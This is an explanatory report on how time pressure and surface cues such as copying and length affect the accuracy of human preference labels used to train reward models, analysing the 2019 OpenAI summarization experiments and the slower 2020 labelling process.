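# How time limits on each comparison affect the accuracy of human preference labels

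## How time pressure can enter a preference label

A preference label records which of two or more outputs a person judged better. Developers of language models collect these labels in large numbers to train models and to rank finished ones. Public websites, for example, rank chatbots by having visitors compare two answers and vote. The rater, the person who makes the judgment, may be a paid labeler, a study participant or a website visitor.

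Raters often have little time for each comparison. To judge two summaries of an article properly, a rater has to read the article and check each summary against it. A rater with half a minute cannot do this and has to choose on some other basis. The usual suspicion is that hurried raters replace the full check with surface cues, which are quickly visible features such as length, neat formatting or wording copied from the source. This would make labels less accurate. It would also lead different raters to err in the same direction, which matters much more for training than the loss of accuracy alone.

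### From labels to a reward model

Most training on preference labels uses a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that the method is appealing because nobody has to write the goal as a formula. The goal is inferred from people's judgments of examples. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers compared pairs of summaries, and the team trained a reward model to predict which summary they would pick. The reward model is a neural network that takes a post and a summary and returns a single number. The team then trained a language model to write summaries that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

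For each labelled pair, the reward model's training minimises this quantity:

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

Here x is the prompt, which is the post. "Preferred" is the output the rater chose and "rejected" is the other one. The function r gives the reward model's score for an output, given the prompt. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the difference between the two scores into the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater would make this choice. The negative logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is high and large when it is low. If the two outputs score the same, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred output scores two points higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores two points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss over the dataset.

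The formula does not account for how the rater made the choice, so a label from a ten-second glance affects the scores as much as one from ten minutes of reading. The scores are fitted to how often raters prefer each output. If 65 raters in 100 prefer output A to output B, the best-fitting scores put A ahead by 0.62, because σ(0.62) is 0.65. If only 40 in 100 prefer A, the best fit puts A behind, even if A is better.

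### Imposed limits, indirect pressure and chosen time

"Time pressure" covers at least three situations, which differ in how much they can show.

An imposed limit is a fixed time after which the material disappears or the rater must answer. This is the cleanest case because the experimenter sets the time. Examples include reading questions that people had to answer in 45 seconds, debate experiments in which a judge working under a timer picks between two sides arguing for opposing answers, and a 2024 test of models trained for human approval, in which evaluators had limited time.

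In commercial labeling, time pressure comes more often from pay, quotas or turnaround demands that reward speed than from a timer on each item. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues wanted fresh labels while the model was still training. They bought them from Scale AI, which changed its usual quality checks partly to provide "very fast turnaround". They also asked raters to pick the best of four outputs instead of two, so that raters could judge four candidates after reading the source once. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues eased the pressure by paying the labelers they hired directly an hourly wage, however many comparisons they finished. But they still kept only labelers who met minimum standards for both speed and agreement with the researchers.

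Chosen time is the time a rater takes when free to stop at any point. Visitors who vote on chatbot comparison sites choose their own time, as do debate judges without a timer. They aren't rushed, but they have little incentive to keep reading. Results from chosen time are hard to interpret because the time depends partly on the item and the rater. Hard comparisons take longer, and careful raters work more slowly. If quick labels are less accurate, more time might still not have improved them. Slow labels may be less accurate because the comparisons were difficult. Studies that log how long paid raters spend have the same problem, since a rater who finishes in 40 seconds may have seen enough or may want to get to the next task.

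### Accuracy needs a trusted answer

To measure whether time pressure makes labels less accurate, researchers need a gold label, an answer treated as correct, to compare them with. Gold labels usually come from careful, untimed readers or from tests. They are easy to defend when a reading question has one right answer or a program either passes its tests or fails them, but harder to defend when the question is which summary is better. Stiennon and colleagues measured accuracy by how often labelers chose the summary that the researchers had chosen, but on the comparisons they studied most closely, the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

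Many datasets have no gold label, and their makers instead report an agreement rate, which is how often two raters choose the same option. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that raw percentages overstate reliability because some agreement happens by luck. The standard remedy is a chance-corrected coefficient such as Cohen's kappa, κ = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance.

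κ corrects for chance agreement but not for mistakes that raters share. Suppose two raters always pick the longer output without reading either one, and the longer output appears on the left half the time. They agree on every item. Chance agreement is 0.5, so κ is (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 1, a perfect score, even if the longer output is always the worse one. Two careful readers who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, agree on only 68% of items, so they look like worse raters by agreement rate than the pair who read nothing.

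A similar gap appears in real data. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) reanalysed 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had scored from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The crowdworkers agreed with each other, with one crowdworker's scores correlating with the average of the other four at 0.61 to 0.63, depending on the quality. But their average correlated with the experts' average at only 0.006 to 0.072. The crowdworkers' scores varied with the article but hardly at all with the system that had written the summary, although most users of such data want to compare systems.

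Narayanan does not identify why the crowd's scores differed from the experts', so haste is only one possible cause. Reliance on summary length does not explain the difference, because the crowd's scores barely tracked length. The panels differed in procedure as well as skill, since the experts worked in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second. The analysis does not establish that the experts were right. It does establish that raters in one group can agree with each other while measuring something different from what another group measures, and that no agreement rate within the first group would reveal this.

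### Random haste and shared shortcuts

A small model makes the difference between the two kinds of error concrete. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a share h of labels follows a surface cue, and the rest come from careful reading, which picks the better output with accuracy a. The cue favours the better output at rate c. Then:

label accuracy = (1 − h)a + hc

Suppose half the labels are hurried (h = 0.5) and the rest are 80% accurate (a = 0.8). If the hurried labels are random, their accuracy c is 0.5 and overall accuracy is 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65. On items where hurried annotators follow a cue that always favours the worse output, c is 0 and overall accuracy drops to 0.40.

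The usual response to unreliable labels is to ask more people and take the majority answer. If three independent raters are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. The table shows this probability, the equivalent for a panel of eleven, and the score gap between the better and the worse output that a reward model would learn if it fitted the labels exactly.

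| Labels on an item | One rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 | +1.39 |
| Half coin flips | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.85 | +0.62 |
| Half follow a misleading cue | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.41 |

When time pressure makes raters answer at random, adding more raters corrects the errors. It doesn't help if hurried raters all rely on the same misleading cue, and it makes the combined label worse once that cue pushes their accuracy below one half. The two kinds of error affect a reward model similarly. Random answers shrink the gap between its scores for good and bad outputs but don't change which scores higher, so a language model trained on those scores still moves toward better outputs. A shared cue that pushes accuracy below one half makes bad outputs score higher, so training moves the model toward them.

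With a = 0.8 and enough raters, careful readers still outvote hurried ones who follow a cue that always points to the wrong answer, as long as fewer than three labels in eight are hurried. Adding raters corrects for random haste only if raters are hurried independently. If a deadline hurries either every rater on an item or none of them, a majority of three reaches an accuracy of only 0.70 in the coin-flip case, and no panel, however large, exceeds 0.75.

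Average accuracy can also completely hide labellers' use of a cue as a shortcut. Suppose the cue favours the better output on 80% of items and the worse one on the other 20%. If the labels are 90% accurate on the first group and 40% accurate on the second, overall accuracy is 80%, the same as for careful reading. Training a language model to raise a score based on these labels would encourage more outputs that have the cue but lack the quality.

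*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives nearly the same formula for distress among raters rather than haste. The paper offers a hypothesis with illustrative numbers, not measurements. It writes the observed preference rate as the undisturbed rate plus f times δ, where f is the share of labels given under disturbed conditions and δ is how far those conditions shift the choice. Replacing f with h and δ with c − a gives the model above. The paper also extends the analysis to the last step of training. A shift from 0.50 to 0.53 in the preference rate moves the fitted score gap by only about 0.12. But at the theoretical optimum, the odds of the language model producing the favoured output are multiplied by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, for example, the odds are multiplied by about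 3.3. So a bias too slight to notice in any one comparison could become a noticeable tendency in the trained model if it recurs across many prompts.

There is little direct evidence about which kind of error real raters make. Stiennon and colleagues found that, on comparisons labelled by several people, a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common choice of three labelers agreed 77% of the time. If errors were independent and every item equally hard, the formula would predict about 81%, a gain of nine points rather than five. Shared shortcuts would produce a shortfall like that, but so would a mix of easy and hard items, or noise in the researchers' own choices, and the figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

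Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many preference labels do not reflect genuine preferences. They examined people's ratings of how harmful various prompts were on a 100-point scale. The less self-consistent half of raters gave ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This is evidence that errors that look careless can skew in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues write that time pressure encourages snap judgments, but they did not vary time, so their result does not show that haste causes the skew.

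Psychologists have studied time pressure far more than AI researchers have, and their findings are consistent with both kinds of error. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (Gonthier, 2023) reviews several ways people respond to time pressure: they do the same mental work faster, consider less of the information, switch to a simpler strategy, or, under severe limits, guess. Guessing corresponds to the coin flips in the model, while considering less information or using a simpler strategy could let a surface cue determine the choice. Gonthier also ran an experiment with Raven's matrices, a test of abstract pattern puzzles. Even a limit generous enough for everyone to finish at a leisurely pace lowered accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation, and participants sped up from the first puzzle by more than the limit required. Puzzles with one right answer are very different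 from choosing between two summaries, so the effect may differ in size there.

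## 2019: fast-turnaround labels and summaries that copy the source

In September 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI published an experiment in which language models trained on preference labels to write summaries learned to copy sentences from the source. They suspected that labelers had favoured copied text because it is quick to check. They did not test this, and later evidence indicates that careful raters could have good reasons for making some of the same choices.

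The team started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, and trained it on four tasks. Two were style tasks, in which the model continued a passage from a book in a happy tone or with vivid physical description. The other two were summarizing Reddit posts from a dataset called TL;DR (short for "too long; didn't read") and summarizing news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For the style tasks 5,000 labels were enough, while the main summarization models used 60,000.

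### Labels on demand

Because labelers chose among four outputs, the reward model's loss extends the two-way formula:

loss = −log( exp r(x, chosen) / Σ exp r(x, yᵢ) )

The sum runs over all four outputs, so the fraction is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeler would choose the output in the numerator. If all four score the same, the probability is 0.25 and the loss is 1.39. The label doesn't record how the labeler would have ranked the other three.

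Ziegler and colleagues gathered labels during training because the model's outputs change as it learns. A reward model that has seen only early outputs may score later ones badly. They therefore kept sending new outputs to labelers and retrained the reward model 19 times along the way. Before training episode n, where an episode is one source text and one generated summary, the run needed this many labels:

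l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

N₀ is the number of labels collected before training began, and N is the final total. Three quarters of the remaining labels were due by the halfway point. If labels ran short, training paused until more arrived.

OpenAI's 2019 post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* reports that labels typically came back about 30 minutes after a sample was generated. *OpenAI achieves 1M data points/week with low-latency, high-quality human preference labeling*, a customer case study from the labeling contractor Scale AI, gives the requirement as a delay of under 30 minutes at roughly 5,000 labels an hour.

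Neither number is a time limit on a comparison, because the half hour includes waiting in a queue and the hourly rate depends on how many people were working. A hundred labelers producing 5,000 labels an hour would have 72 seconds for each one, while five hundred would have six minutes. A source could be up to 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and each of the four summaries up to 75, for a total of perhaps 600 words. An ordinary reader needs two or three minutes to read that once, before any checking. So the turnaround demand could have forced labelers to skim or left them plenty of time, depending on staffing, which Ziegler and colleagues do not report.

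There is more direct evidence that fast turnaround also makes quality control harder. A common safeguard is to have labelers review each other's work, which takes time. In a November 2019 notice, Scale AI said that OpenAI's latency requirements created a new challenge, which was to maintain quality without this review. Scale's solution was to mix test questions into the freelancers' real work and remove those who did badly on them. To create the test questions, a small group of trusted labelers learned the task from written instructions and about 100 examples labeled by the OpenAI team. They then answered a large number of questions, and Scale kept those on which several of them agreed.

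The filter had two weaknesses that matter for the copying result. First, the answers to its benchmark questions came mostly from agreement among trusted labelers, with only occasional checks against the researchers' own labels. If the trusted labelers used a shortcut, freelancers who used the same one would pass. Second, the benchmark questions all showed outputs from the original GPT-2. As training changed the model, those questions stopped resembling the real ones, and a freelancer could in principle have told them apart. Scale could also detect a poor worker too late, after some of that worker's labels had gone into the reward model.

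### Models that copy

Ziegler and colleagues compared five kinds of summary: the human-written ones that came with each dataset, and those produced by GPT-2 with no extra training, GPT-2 after supervised training (learning to imitate the human-written summaries), GPT-2 trained on preference labels alone, and GPT-2 given supervised training and then trained on the labels. The table combines OpenAI's count of sentences copied whole from the source with the authors' own check, on 30 items from each dataset, of whether each summary made only statements that the source supports.

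| Summaries | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 1% | 3% | no count | no count |
| GPT-2, no extra training | 4% | 8% | 6/30 | 6/30 |
| Supervised | 3% | 16% | 8/30 | 19/30 |
| Supervised, then labels | 6% | 30% | 11/30 | 20/30 |
| Labels alone | 71% | 98% | 26/30 | 29/30 |

The model trained on labels alone became what Ziegler and colleagues called a "smart copier", which copied from the source selectively. On news articles, its summary opened with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% when the article began with an uninformative tag such as "Winner:". On Reddit, the rate fell from 28% to 0.2% when the post began with a greeting or filler word like "hey" or "so". Ziegler and colleagues did not credit the labels with this, because GPT-2 without this training also skipped such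 openings.

In the final evaluation, three labelers judged each of 1,024 items per comparison. A majority preferred the copying model's summaries to the supervised model's on 97% of Reddit posts and 80% of news articles, and to the human-written ones on 96% and 84%. The researchers found the wins over human-written summaries worrying, since a model of this size should not beat people so easily.

OpenAI's labelers preferred lead-3, a summary made by copying the first three sentences of the source, to the human-written summaries on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. They also preferred it to the model trained with 60,000 labels and two million episodes, by 55–45 on Reddit and 60–40 on news.

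ROUGE, an automatic metric that scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a human-written one, gave a different ranking. The copying model averaged 28.7 on news and 11.2 on Reddit, against 31.1 and 11.9 for the supervised model. But ROUGE uses the human-written summary as the right answer, so flaws in that summary distort the score, and the summaries in the news dataset turned out to have many flaws.

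### Safe to copy, or quick to check

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations, and they are compatible.

One explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labelers to choose summaries that were useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on their own, and to mark down any that included information missing from the source. They did not tell labelers to mark down copying. For news, they also counted against a summary any quotation that did not appear word for word in the article. Untrained GPT-2 copied occasionally, and its copied summaries were accurate when only one summary in five was. A conscientious labeler would have picked the copied summary, the reward model would have learned to score copying highly, and training would have made copying more common. The accuracy counts in the table fit this explanation well. Models that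 paraphrased did it badly, swapping names or joining sentences that did not belong together, so a labeler who cared about accuracy had good reason to prefer copied summaries.

On this account the labels were not wrong. They recorded what the instructions asked for, and the instructions left out something the researchers wanted.

Ziegler and colleagues argue that accuracy cannot fully explain the preference for copying, because labelers also preferred copied text to human-written summaries, which ought to be accurate already. Their other proposed explanation is that looking for copied sentences is very easy, so labelers who mainly do that can work quickly. OpenAI asserts more bluntly in its post that labelers want to work as fast as possible and can do so with the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." In the paper's abstract, Ziegler and colleagues write only that the models "may be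 exploiting" simple heuristics.

A shortcut like that would have been hard to catch with the benchmark questions, which used outputs from untrained GPT-2. Among those outputs, a copied summary was usually the accurate one, so a labeler following the rule would often have given the same answer as a labeler who read everything. In the simple model above, c, the rate at which the cue favours the better output, was probably high on Scale's test questions. It could have been much lower in a comparison between a copied opening and a good paraphrase.

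### Testing the haste explanation

Ziegler and colleagues inferred haste from what labelers chose, without direct evidence. They report no time per comparison, for individuals or on average, and had no group of labelers working at a slower pace. They also don't say how Scale paid its freelancers, so even the claim that labelers wanted to hurry rests on general assumptions about piecework.

Comparing the study's online and offline models doesn't show the effect of time pressure, because the labels for both were collected under the same fast turnaround requirement. The online models used labels that arrived during training, while the offline models used only labels for untrained GPT-2's outputs. Offline labels didn't need a fast turnaround, but the team had at first believed that labelling during training would be crucial, and it applied the requirement to them too. Labelers preferred the online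 models on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, which is some evidence about the value of fresh samples.

The style tasks come closer to a useful comparison, because labelers had the same turnaround but much less to read. Each style question had at most about 160 tokens of text, compared with 800 for a summary question. Ziegler and colleagues report no comparable mismatch on the style tasks, and labelers preferred the trained models' happy and descriptive passages to untrained GPT-2's on 88% and 86% of items, respectively. These results would be expected if a tight schedule reduces accuracy only when the reading is long, but also if "which of these is happiest?" is an easier question than "which of these is the best summary?" The comparison is therefore weak evidence that haste caused the mismatch on summaries.

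The preference for lead-3 over the trained model is harder to explain by the rule OpenAI described. On Reddit the rule explains the result, since lead-3 copies everything and the trained model copied 71% of its sentences. On news both copied nearly everything, so a labeler who chose whatever was copied would have had almost no basis for choosing. Yet the preference for lead-3 was stronger on news, at 60–40. With 1,024 items the sampling error is under two points, although separate training runs differed a good deal (on Reddit, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time). Labelers must have been using something besides copying. They may have judged, correctly, that news stories put the main facts first. Or they may have read only the top of the article and recognised lead-3 there, which would be a more drastic shortcut than choosing copied text.

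Much of the haste argument depends on the human-written summaries being good. In its post, OpenAI reports finding them accurate and better at capturing the overall message. However, the count of accurate summaries covers only the four versions of GPT-2, so there is no figure for the human-written summaries to compare with the 29 out of 30 for copying.

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected the expert ratings of CNN and Daily Mail summaries that Narayanan later reanalysed. The experts had all written about summarization, and in a second round they revisited scores on which they had sharply disagreed, so the process was much slower than fast-turnaround labelling. They rated lead-3 above the human-written summaries on all four qualities: coherence (4.16 to 3.26), factual consistency with the article (4.98 to 4.47), fluency (4.94 to 4.79) and relevance (4.14 to 3.77).

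The reason was the dataset, whose "summaries" are bullet points from the news sites joined into a paragraph. Fabbri and colleagues found that these often contained links or teasers for other stories. Raters treated this material as made up because it did not appear in the article. Stiennon and colleagues also examined why their own, more closely supervised labelers liked lead-3, and judged the labelers' reasons sound.

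So on news, careful people make the same choice that Ziegler and colleagues attributed to hurried ones, which removes the main reason to think haste was needed to explain the result. This doesn't prove that the 2019 labelers were careful, because a person who reads everything and a person who spots copied text and moves on can pick the same summary. Average scores from three experts also can't be converted into the 89% of articles on which labelers preferred lead-3.

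*SummEval* covers only the news articles. The human-written summaries for Reddit are what posters typed under their own posts, and some are jokes. One long, heartfelt post about a musician has the summary "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and even a labeler with plenty of time could prefer three real sentences to that. The team also cut model summaries and lead-3 to a similar length but left the posters' summaries as they were, and many people will choose a fuller summary over a seven-word one. The published figures are not enough to determine how much of the 97% comes from careless posters and how much from careless labelers.

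Separating the explanations would have required pairs in which the copied summary was the worse one, such as three irrelevant sentences lifted from the middle of an article against a correct paraphrase of its main point. Labelers randomly assigned a short or long time limit could then have judged the same pairs. If the hurried group had chosen the irrelevant copy more often, that would have supported the haste explanation. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) is the closest thing to a later replication, but it doesn't help because it set out to reproduce the results on the style tasks.

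### What the agreement rates add

Ziegler and colleagues also measured how often people chose the same output. For each of two tasks, they took 100 questions, each answered by five labelers, and two authors also answered them. Each question had four options, so random choices would agree 25% of the time.

| Pair | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| Author and labeler | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
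| Two authors | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

In the paper's main text, 38% for sentiment and 46% for Reddit are the rates at which authors agreed with labelers, but in the appendix table they are the rates at which labelers agreed with each other. The table is the better guide because it lists each kind of pair separately, with its margin of error.

Read that way, the Reddit column shows labelers agreeing with each other more than with the authors, the reverse of the pattern for sentiment. The eight-point gap on Reddit is not large compared with its error margins, but a rough calculation makes it look more interesting. Correcting for chance as before gives κ = 0.48 for two authors and 0.17 for an author and a labeler. Suppose people agree beyond chance only because each of them sometimes spots the same best summary, with mistakes spread evenly over the other three. Then κ for any pair is the product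 of the two people's reliabilities. An author's reliability is √0.48, or 0.69, and a labeler's is 0.17/0.69, or 0.25. Two labelers should then have a κ of about 0.06 and agree on roughly 30% of questions, but they agreed on 46%. For sentiment, the same calculation predicts 35%, close to the actual 38%.

Labelers judging Reddit summaries therefore probably shared a standard that the authors did not use. Hurried people using the same shortcut would produce this pattern, as would unhurried people who took the instructions about accuracy more literally than the people who wrote them. Some of the excess could also come from unusually tempting wrong answers, which the calculation does not account for, and 100 questions is a small sample.

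Using these rates to explain the copying has another problem. All 100 questions showed outputs from untrained GPT-2, which copied only 4% of its sentences on Reddit, so the rates describe how people judged clumsy, mostly false paraphrases. Nobody measured how often authors and labelers agreed on the copied summaries that the trained model later produced, where disagreement mattered most.

Whether or not individual labelers rushed, "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" attributes the limits of its results to data quality, made worse by collecting labels during training. It acknowledges a failure to detect and penalize the preference for copying. The team often discovered drops in label quality only after a training run had finished. They planned to switch to large batches, training the reward model on one batch and holding it fixed while the language model learned, so that labels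 could take far longer to come back. The paper also suggests asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it, instead of asking only which is best. A labeler who can pick the copied summary without reading the article would find it hard to explain what a summary left out.

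## 2020–2021: what slower labelling of summaries changed

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarizing Reddit posts with a rebuilt labelling process. They wanted to avoid another model that, like the one from 2019, pleased labelers but disappointed researchers. Labelers no longer had to return answers while a model was training, and they agreed with the researchers much more often than before. But the team also changed the labelers' pay, training and instructions, as well as the posts and the models, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of time alone.

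### From first instructions to finished label

The researchers first did many comparisons themselves, then hired a few labelers and discussed their disagreements with them before writing instructions for a larger group. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors at an hourly wage, according to its post *learning to summarize with human feedback*.

New labelers began with paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they were immediately told which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Labelers who were too slow or agreed too rarely with the researchers did not continue. Stiennon and colleagues do not give the minimum speed. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but a speed requirement still gives labelers a reason not to take too long.

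For the main labeling, the team sent out comparisons in large batches and trained a new reward model after each batch on all the labels collected so far, so training didn't have to pause for individual labels. For each comparison, the labeler first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each one seemed to mean, which the team called a "naive interpretation". The labeler then read the post and rated the summaries on a 9-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was.

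The written step was meant to expose ambiguity that readers stop noticing once they know the story. It also hindered the shortcut that Ziegler and colleagues had suspected in 2019, checking for copied sentences, because labelers couldn't see the source during that step. They could still look for copied wording in the second stage, but by then they had read both summaries closely enough to paraphrase them.

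Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, and the team used disagreements on these questions to give labelers feedback. Labelers could ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and some had video calls with the researchers. The team fired the lowest performers. To check whether labelers' standards were drifting, the team included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and the posters' own in most batches. The labelers' preference between the two stayed roughly constant.

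The instructions changed too. The 2020 version listed six qualities, roughly in order of weight: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, concision and style. Accuracy, which the 2019 instructions had stressed, now came third. Copying makes it easy to be accurate but hard to capture the essence of a rambling post, so this change alone could have made copied summaries less popular.

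Stiennon and colleagues do not report how long each comparison took, only that the training set of about 65,000 comparisons took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means 2,000 hours, the average is just under two minutes per comparison, and if it means 6,000, the average is about five and a half. A post of the maximum length and two summaries total perhaps 450 words, which take about two minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The slower process may therefore have given labelers plenty of time for each comparison, or barely enough.

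### Agreement, corrected for chance

On pairs of summaries from their smaller supervised model, Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers agreed with researchers 77% ± 2% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% ± 4% of the time. They estimated that labelers agreed with researchers 73% ± 3% of the time on average across all the reward model's training data.

The 2019 rate for Reddit summaries was 38% with four options, or κ = 0.17 after correcting for chance. With two options, chance alone gives 50%, so the 2020 figure is:

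κ = (0.77 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.54

The 73% figure gives a κ of 0.46 for 2020. The researchers' agreement with each other barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.46, so labelers went from about a third of the researchers' level of consistency to roughly the same level.

Correcting for chance doesn't make the two tasks equivalent. Suppose two people rank four summaries identically except that they swap the top two. They disagree on the best of four but would agree on five of the six possible pairs. A simple model that allows for this treats each person's opinion of a summary as a normally distributed score, with correlation ρ between any two people's scores. Two people then agree on a pair with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. The four-way rate has no such simple formula, but a numerical calculation gives the ρ implied by each rate that Ziegler and colleagues measured, and the pairwise formula then gives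 the rate to expect if they had used pairs. The 2020 column covers summaries from the smaller supervised model.

| Who is compared | Best of four, 2019 | Equivalent for pairs | Pairs, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 46% | about 67% | 69% |
| Labeler and researcher | 38% | about 61% | 77% |
| Two researchers | 61% | about 77% | 73% |

By this calculation, labelers agreed with each other about as often in 2020 as in 2019, but they agreed with the researchers more often. If the 2019 labelers had mostly made random, careless mistakes, more care should have raised both rates. The pattern fits better if the 2019 labelers shared a standard of their own, as their agreement rates had already suggested, and labelers later adopted the researchers' standard instead. The old standard could still have been a way to save time. Dropping a common shortcut would have made labelers agree with each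 other less, while reading carefully would have made them agree more, and the two effects might have cancelled out.

Several other differences make the comparison rough. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where either person was indifferent, which removes many of the hardest ones and raises agreement. Their supervised model also wrote better summaries than the untrained GPT-2 of the 2019 test, which would lower agreement, because people agree more easily about blunders than about small differences in quality. The team had dismissed labelers who disagreed with it, so the high agreement partly reflects selection. The 77% also seems slightly high by chance. If labelers and researchers had all applied one standard with independent errors, their rates in the last column would imply about 71% agreement between the groups. The 73% for the whole training set is the safer number.

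Labelers still disagreed on some comparisons for reasons unrelated to hurry. In one post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 worries about shopping for wedding dresses with her future mother-in-law. One summary covered her main worries but wrongly described her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and giving offence. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. Researchers, too, agreed on only about 65% of the most difficult comparisons, but on about 95% of comparisons they had discussed with each other.

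Fabbri and colleagues found a similar jump in agreement among the experts in *SummEval*. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected coefficient, rose from 0.41 after the first round to 0.71 after the second. Before the second round, the experts had agreed less than the crowdworkers, who scored 0.49. Extra time raises agreement when people spend it going over specific disagreements. It is harder to tell whether it raises accuracy as much, since people who see each other's answers may simply converge.

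Stiennon and colleagues also tried discarding the weaker labels. The reward model got worse when they left out labels that labelers had marked with low confidence, and it did not improve when they left out the workers who agreed least with the researchers. This would be expected if the errors left in the data were mostly random, because such labels still favor the better summary on average. If the discarded labels had consistently followed a misleading cue, removing them should have improved the model.

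### Copying on Reddit and on news

In 2019, labelers had overwhelmingly preferred lead-3 to the human-written summaries of both Reddit posts and news articles. Under the new process, their preferences differed between the two kinds of text.

Stiennon and colleagues report that simple copying performed poorly with their labelers on Reddit posts. The reward models trained on those labelers' judgments are consistent with this. The larger model scored the poster's own summary above the post's first three sentences (lead-3) on 56% of posts, and the smaller model did so on 63%. Reward models only approximate human preferences, but these results would be unlikely if the labelers had favored copied openings as strongly as the 2019 labelers did.

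The choice of posts and summaries helps explain the reversal. The team kept only forums that a general reader could follow, removed summaries with a lot of profanity, and required human-written summaries to be 24 to 48 tokens long, having found that those under 16 tokens were usually poor. The length requirement would have excluded the seven-word joke about Emma's music. Labelers in 2020 were therefore comparing copied text with better human summaries, and even the 2019 labelers might have favored lead-3 less in that comparison.

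Labelers still slightly preferred copied wording. Given two summaries from the smaller supervised model, they chose the one that shared more wording with the post 58% of the time. Researchers did so 62% of the time, plus or minus about four points. Since labelers favoured copying no more than the researchers did, their preference wasn't obviously a shortcut. Ziegler and colleagues published no such figure for 2019, so we can't tell whether the preference had weakened.

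Training on the new labels did not produce models that copied heavily. The share of two-word sequences in the larger model's Reddit summaries that also appeared in the post, in the same order, fell from 49% after supervised training to 46% after training on labels. For the smaller model, it rose from 49% to 53%. These results don't show that the new labels prevented copying, because both models started from supervised training. The 2019 model that started the same way had also copied few whole sentences on Reddit (6%), even though its labels were collected under the fast turnaround. The 2019 model that copied to an extreme degree was trained on labels alone, and the 2020 team did not train an equivalent.

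A different surface cue, length, kept more of its influence under the slower process. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the trained models drifted toward writing the longest summaries allowed. Adjusting for length cut the larger model's win rate against human-written summaries from about 70% to 65%. The reward model favored length more strongly than people did. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it at most two thirds of the time. When the improvement made the summary longer, the reward model preferred it 89% of the time, almost exactly as often as people did. Preferring a longer summary is often sensible because it can cover more. This is one reason length is also hard to interpret in votes on chatbot websites.

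On news, labelers still rated lead-3 above the human-written summaries, giving it an average of 6.23 out of 7 for overall quality against 5.54. Part of the gap was due to length, since lead-3 averaged 475 characters and the human-written summaries 314. Among lead-3 summaries, each extra 100 characters went with 0.34 more points, so trimming them to the average length of the human-written ones would be expected to lower their score by about 0.55, to 5.68. Among the human-written summaries, the increase was only 0.14 points per 100 characters, a rate that would leave lead-3 at 6.00.

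The researchers found it odd that three copied sentences had beaten human summaries, so they examined a sample of 143 articles. Labelers had rated lead-3 at least three points above the human summary in 20 of them, and at least three points below it in only seven. The researchers read the labelers' explanations for the 20 and thought they made sense. In 13 cases, the human summary left out a key point of the article, often because the news site had written the summary for people who had already seen the headline. In 10, it included information that was not in the article, which labelers marked down as invented, as the experts in *SummEval* had. At least three summaries had both faults.

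Without those 20 articles, the human-written summaries would have gained about half a point on lead-3, closing most of the 0.69-point gap. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing extreme cases from one side will shrink any gap. The check was also not blind, because the researchers could see the labelers' reasons when judging their choices. Still, a missing key point or an added fact is easy to verify, and other work on the same dataset supports the same conclusion.

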